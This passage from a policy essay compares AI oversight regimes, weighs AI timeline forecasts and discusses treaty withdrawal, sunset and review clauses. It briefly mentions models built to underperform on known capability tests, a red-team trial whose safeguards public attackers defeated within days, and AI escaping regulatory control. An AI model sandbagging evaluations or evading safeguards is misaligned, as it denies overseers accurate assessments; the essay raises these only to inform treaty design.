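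The last plan assumes that a year of talks would show for certain whether the large states will accept inspectors. The group would then choose the registry if they will and licensing if not. Over ten years, what the group learns is worth more than the year of protection it loses. If the talks took two years, the total would fall to 303 points and the group would do better to join the registry at once. Over three years, this plan is the worst of the four. Real talks also rarely give a certain answer.

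*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, notes that an option in the economic sense requires a credible right, a limited loss and a real decision to make later. By that test, the inspections are a gamble, because the large states can refuse them. The right to bring licences back is an option only if the treaty grants it and the group keeps its licensing law and enough testers ready.

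### How fast AI may move

The choice between licensing and the registry can depend on how fast the group expects AI to progress. If AI escapes any regime's control after three years, only those years matter, and choosing the registry over licensing leaves the group 16.6 points worse off. The registry puts it 21.2 points ahead if all ten years matter. Licensing is therefore the better choice if the group thinks the three-year case is more than about 56% likely.

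Forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. In one of the faster forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

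Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. This evidence is imprecise, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast has also moved quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's timelines had become only slightly shorter, and the most bullish of them gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his date for an earlier milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

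Many other forecasts are much slower:

- Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that an expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human.
- Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The researchers answered in December 2024, and only about 10% of those invited replied.
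- Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Recent results favour forecasters who expected faster AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitics, underestimated AI progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the slowest forecasts, but 18 months of results can't settle a disagreement about the 2030s.

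None of these milestones is the same as AI that escapes every regime. If a group treated them as the same and started its regime in 2027, the fastest forecasts could lead it to choose licensing. On the same assumptions, Astral Codex Ten's figures imply about a one-in-three chance of such AI by the end of 2029, which would favour the registry.

Fast progress can favour the regime that is weaker at the start. Suppose that after two years AI becomes twice as dangerous but oversight still works, so each later year counts double. Licensing then scores 540 and the registry 604, and the registry's lead grows. The group has to judge whether rapid progress would make later oversight useless or more valuable.

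*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), which models an AI race mathematically, similarly finds that regulators need to know the race's timescale, because badly timed rules can hold back useful innovation without making anyone safer.

### Steps that help under several regimes

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest three lines of preparatory work that would help whether governments choose non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly.

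Governments can study how existing institutions might handle some of AI oversight, since a grand treaty may be impossible for now. They can also study how small agreements grow. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 190 members, and the Financial Action Task Force grew from the G7 to 40 members.

The third step is to develop ways of monitoring advanced chips, which could include tracking devices in the chips and a requirement that sellers throughout the supply chain know their customers. The resulting records would make it harder for a state to break out of an agreement, and inspectors might later need less intrusive powers. A licensing regulator could also use the records to find unlicensed training runs, and a registry could use them to find missing entries.

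Emery-Xu and colleagues base this list on reasoning rather than trials. Chip monitoring is less neutral than it looks, because a system that American companies design and run would give the US government information that other governments lack. States that want to keep their options open should share control of the records from the start.

Other early steps close off alternatives. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap on training could prevent a monopoly from developing later, because it keeps competitors level. A government whose long-term goal is a monopoly should therefore be wary of a cap as a temporary measure.

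### How an agreement to limit AI might end

Most proposals to limit AI development say little about when the limits should be relaxed or removed. Finke (2026) examines this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He imagines that NATO's members and China have signed an agreement to cap training computation, and assumes that they comply mainly because they fear for their reputations.

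Finke surveyed major treaties on arms, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

Withdrawal clauses in arms control treaties have a mixed record. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it, and announced it again in 2003, but many members don't recognise its departure. A treaty can also fail without anyone leaving it. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, yet members accuse one another of violating it, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation.

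Finke uses four criteria to grade seven possible conditions for relaxing a cap. Accuracy means the condition shows whether the danger has fallen. Verifiability means members can tell when someone has met the condition. The other two criteria are how much freedom the condition leaves to states and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom of states | Precedent |
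|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that lead a member to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
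| A condition that members specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's judgements, and some are debatable. He rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. He rates an absence of incidents as easy to verify but notes that people may disagree over whether the AI or its user caused the harm. A state that wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents.

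Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy, and nobody yet knows how to measure it. Finke suggests testing whether attackers can make a capable model produce harmful output. In one such trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected system and none of them defeated it in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its cap too soon.

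Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If members can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the cap by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a member could withdraw with four months' notice.

This gives governments time to learn, but a deadlock favours states that want the cap to end. A state that expects to win an AI race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to expire. Finke suggests that it might be enough for some members to agree to move to the next phase. Governments could also keep the cap in force during a deadlock but raise it slightly each year, so that neither side gets everything it wants by refusing to agree.

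### Writing the way out

Sunset clauses end a rule on a set date unless members renew it. Cihon and colleagues count them among the designs that have often helped institutions keep up with technology. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an American draft bill from June 2026 that would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. If federal law proved inadequate, the states would get their power back without persuading Congress.

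Drafters have to choose carefully which rule will lapse. In the running example, it should be the group's promise not to license. The large states want that promise to be permanent, so the group could have it lapse only if inspectors have not started work by a fixed date. The large states could then make the promise permanent by letting the inspectors start in time.

Review dates are too slow for AI, because forecasters can change their minds about it within three months. A treaty can also require a review when models reach certain capabilities. For example, members might have to meet within 30 days if two national testing institutes find that a model can break into a specified set of protected networks without human help. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends rules that let officials act early, scale up their response and adapt as conditions change.

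Developers can design a model to do badly on a known test, and Finke notes that nobody has defined capability levels that withstand this. The institutes should therefore be able to change the test without reopening the treaty. A trigger that leads to a meeting is also safer than one that changes the limits automatically, since a false alarm then takes up only some officials' time.

The meeting will achieve little if every member has to agree. Suppose a treaty has 20 members and each has a 95% chance of supporting a sensible change. If they decide independently, all 20 will agree only 36% of the time, but at least 15 will almost always agree. The treaty could let three-quarters of its members revise technical rules, such as the compute threshold, and require unanimity only for new basic duties.

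A simple majority of states could still drive out a member the regime can't do without. The rule could avoid this by also requiring support from most of the states that host frontier developers. Each of those states would lose its veto but would be unlikely to be outvoted by countries with nothing at stake.

An oversight treaty needs an explicit withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal provision, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. States that fear being trapped may then stay out or break the rules.

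The right length of notice for withdrawal depends on which danger worries the drafters. Finke's four months is meant to let members respond if a country outside the treaty starts building a large data centre. The fastest such project so far took about that long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require 12 months, during which the departing state would have to help the others make sure that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving.

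A four-month notice period gives the remaining members little protection if the departing state already has the chips. The hypothetical site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. But the proposal by Scher and colleagues leaves so little freedom after withdrawal that many states might not join. A compromise would be a short notice period for states without large stocks of chips and a longer one for the rest, with inspections continuing until the last day.

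Finally, the treaty should name the kinds of successor that may receive its records, keep the same secrecy rules in force and require a common format. If a registry becomes an inspection agency, the inspectors will need the old entries to see how many chips and training runs each developer has declared. But developers may have filed those entries on the understanding that only a few officials would read them. A state that leaves the treaty should not be able to withdraw what it has already filed.

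### Signs that a regime is failing

Members should agree in advance which signs would lead them to reconsider their choice of regime, because once a regime has staff and supporters, someone will find a reason to dismiss any bad result.

The first signs of relocation appear in plans for new data centres and in chip sales. The group can calculate how much relocation would make licensing less effective than the registry. If licensing cuts each licensed developer's risk by 50%, it must cover more than 38% of frontier development to beat the registry's 19% reduction in overall risk. A fall in coverage to 45% would be a reason to start talks about an alternative.

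Export controls show how activity can move beyond a regime's reach. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that at least two Chinese data centres had advanced Nvidia chips that the United States had not approved for export to China. It also reports that Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules to limit Chinese access through other countries. The controls may still have reduced China's supply, but enforcing them now affects four more countries.

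Models missing from the registry are harder to count, so officials have to estimate their number from chip sales and electricity records. If missing entries reduced the registry's coverage from 95% to below about 79%, the registry would lose its ten-year lead over licensing, even if the chance of inspection stayed the same. Late paperwork can be an early warning, though it may only mean that an office is short of staff. Under the Paris Agreement, countries had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 members had done so by September, according to Finke.

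Late inspections weaken the case for the registry even if everyone still promises to allow them. In the example, the registry loses about 16 points on average for each year of delay, so a delay of roughly 16 months would eliminate its advantage. The group should ask what is causing the delay. A shortage of inspectors calls for money and training, while repeated refusals of entry suggest that the large states never intended to accept inspections.

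Members may also start to join a rival regime. This can be harmless if the two share information and impose compatible duties. It becomes serious when members send their entries only to the rival, stop paying their contributions or accept duties that prevent inspections. Losing one state that hosts frontier developers may do more damage than losing ten that don't, so the group should track the remaining members' share of development as well as their number.
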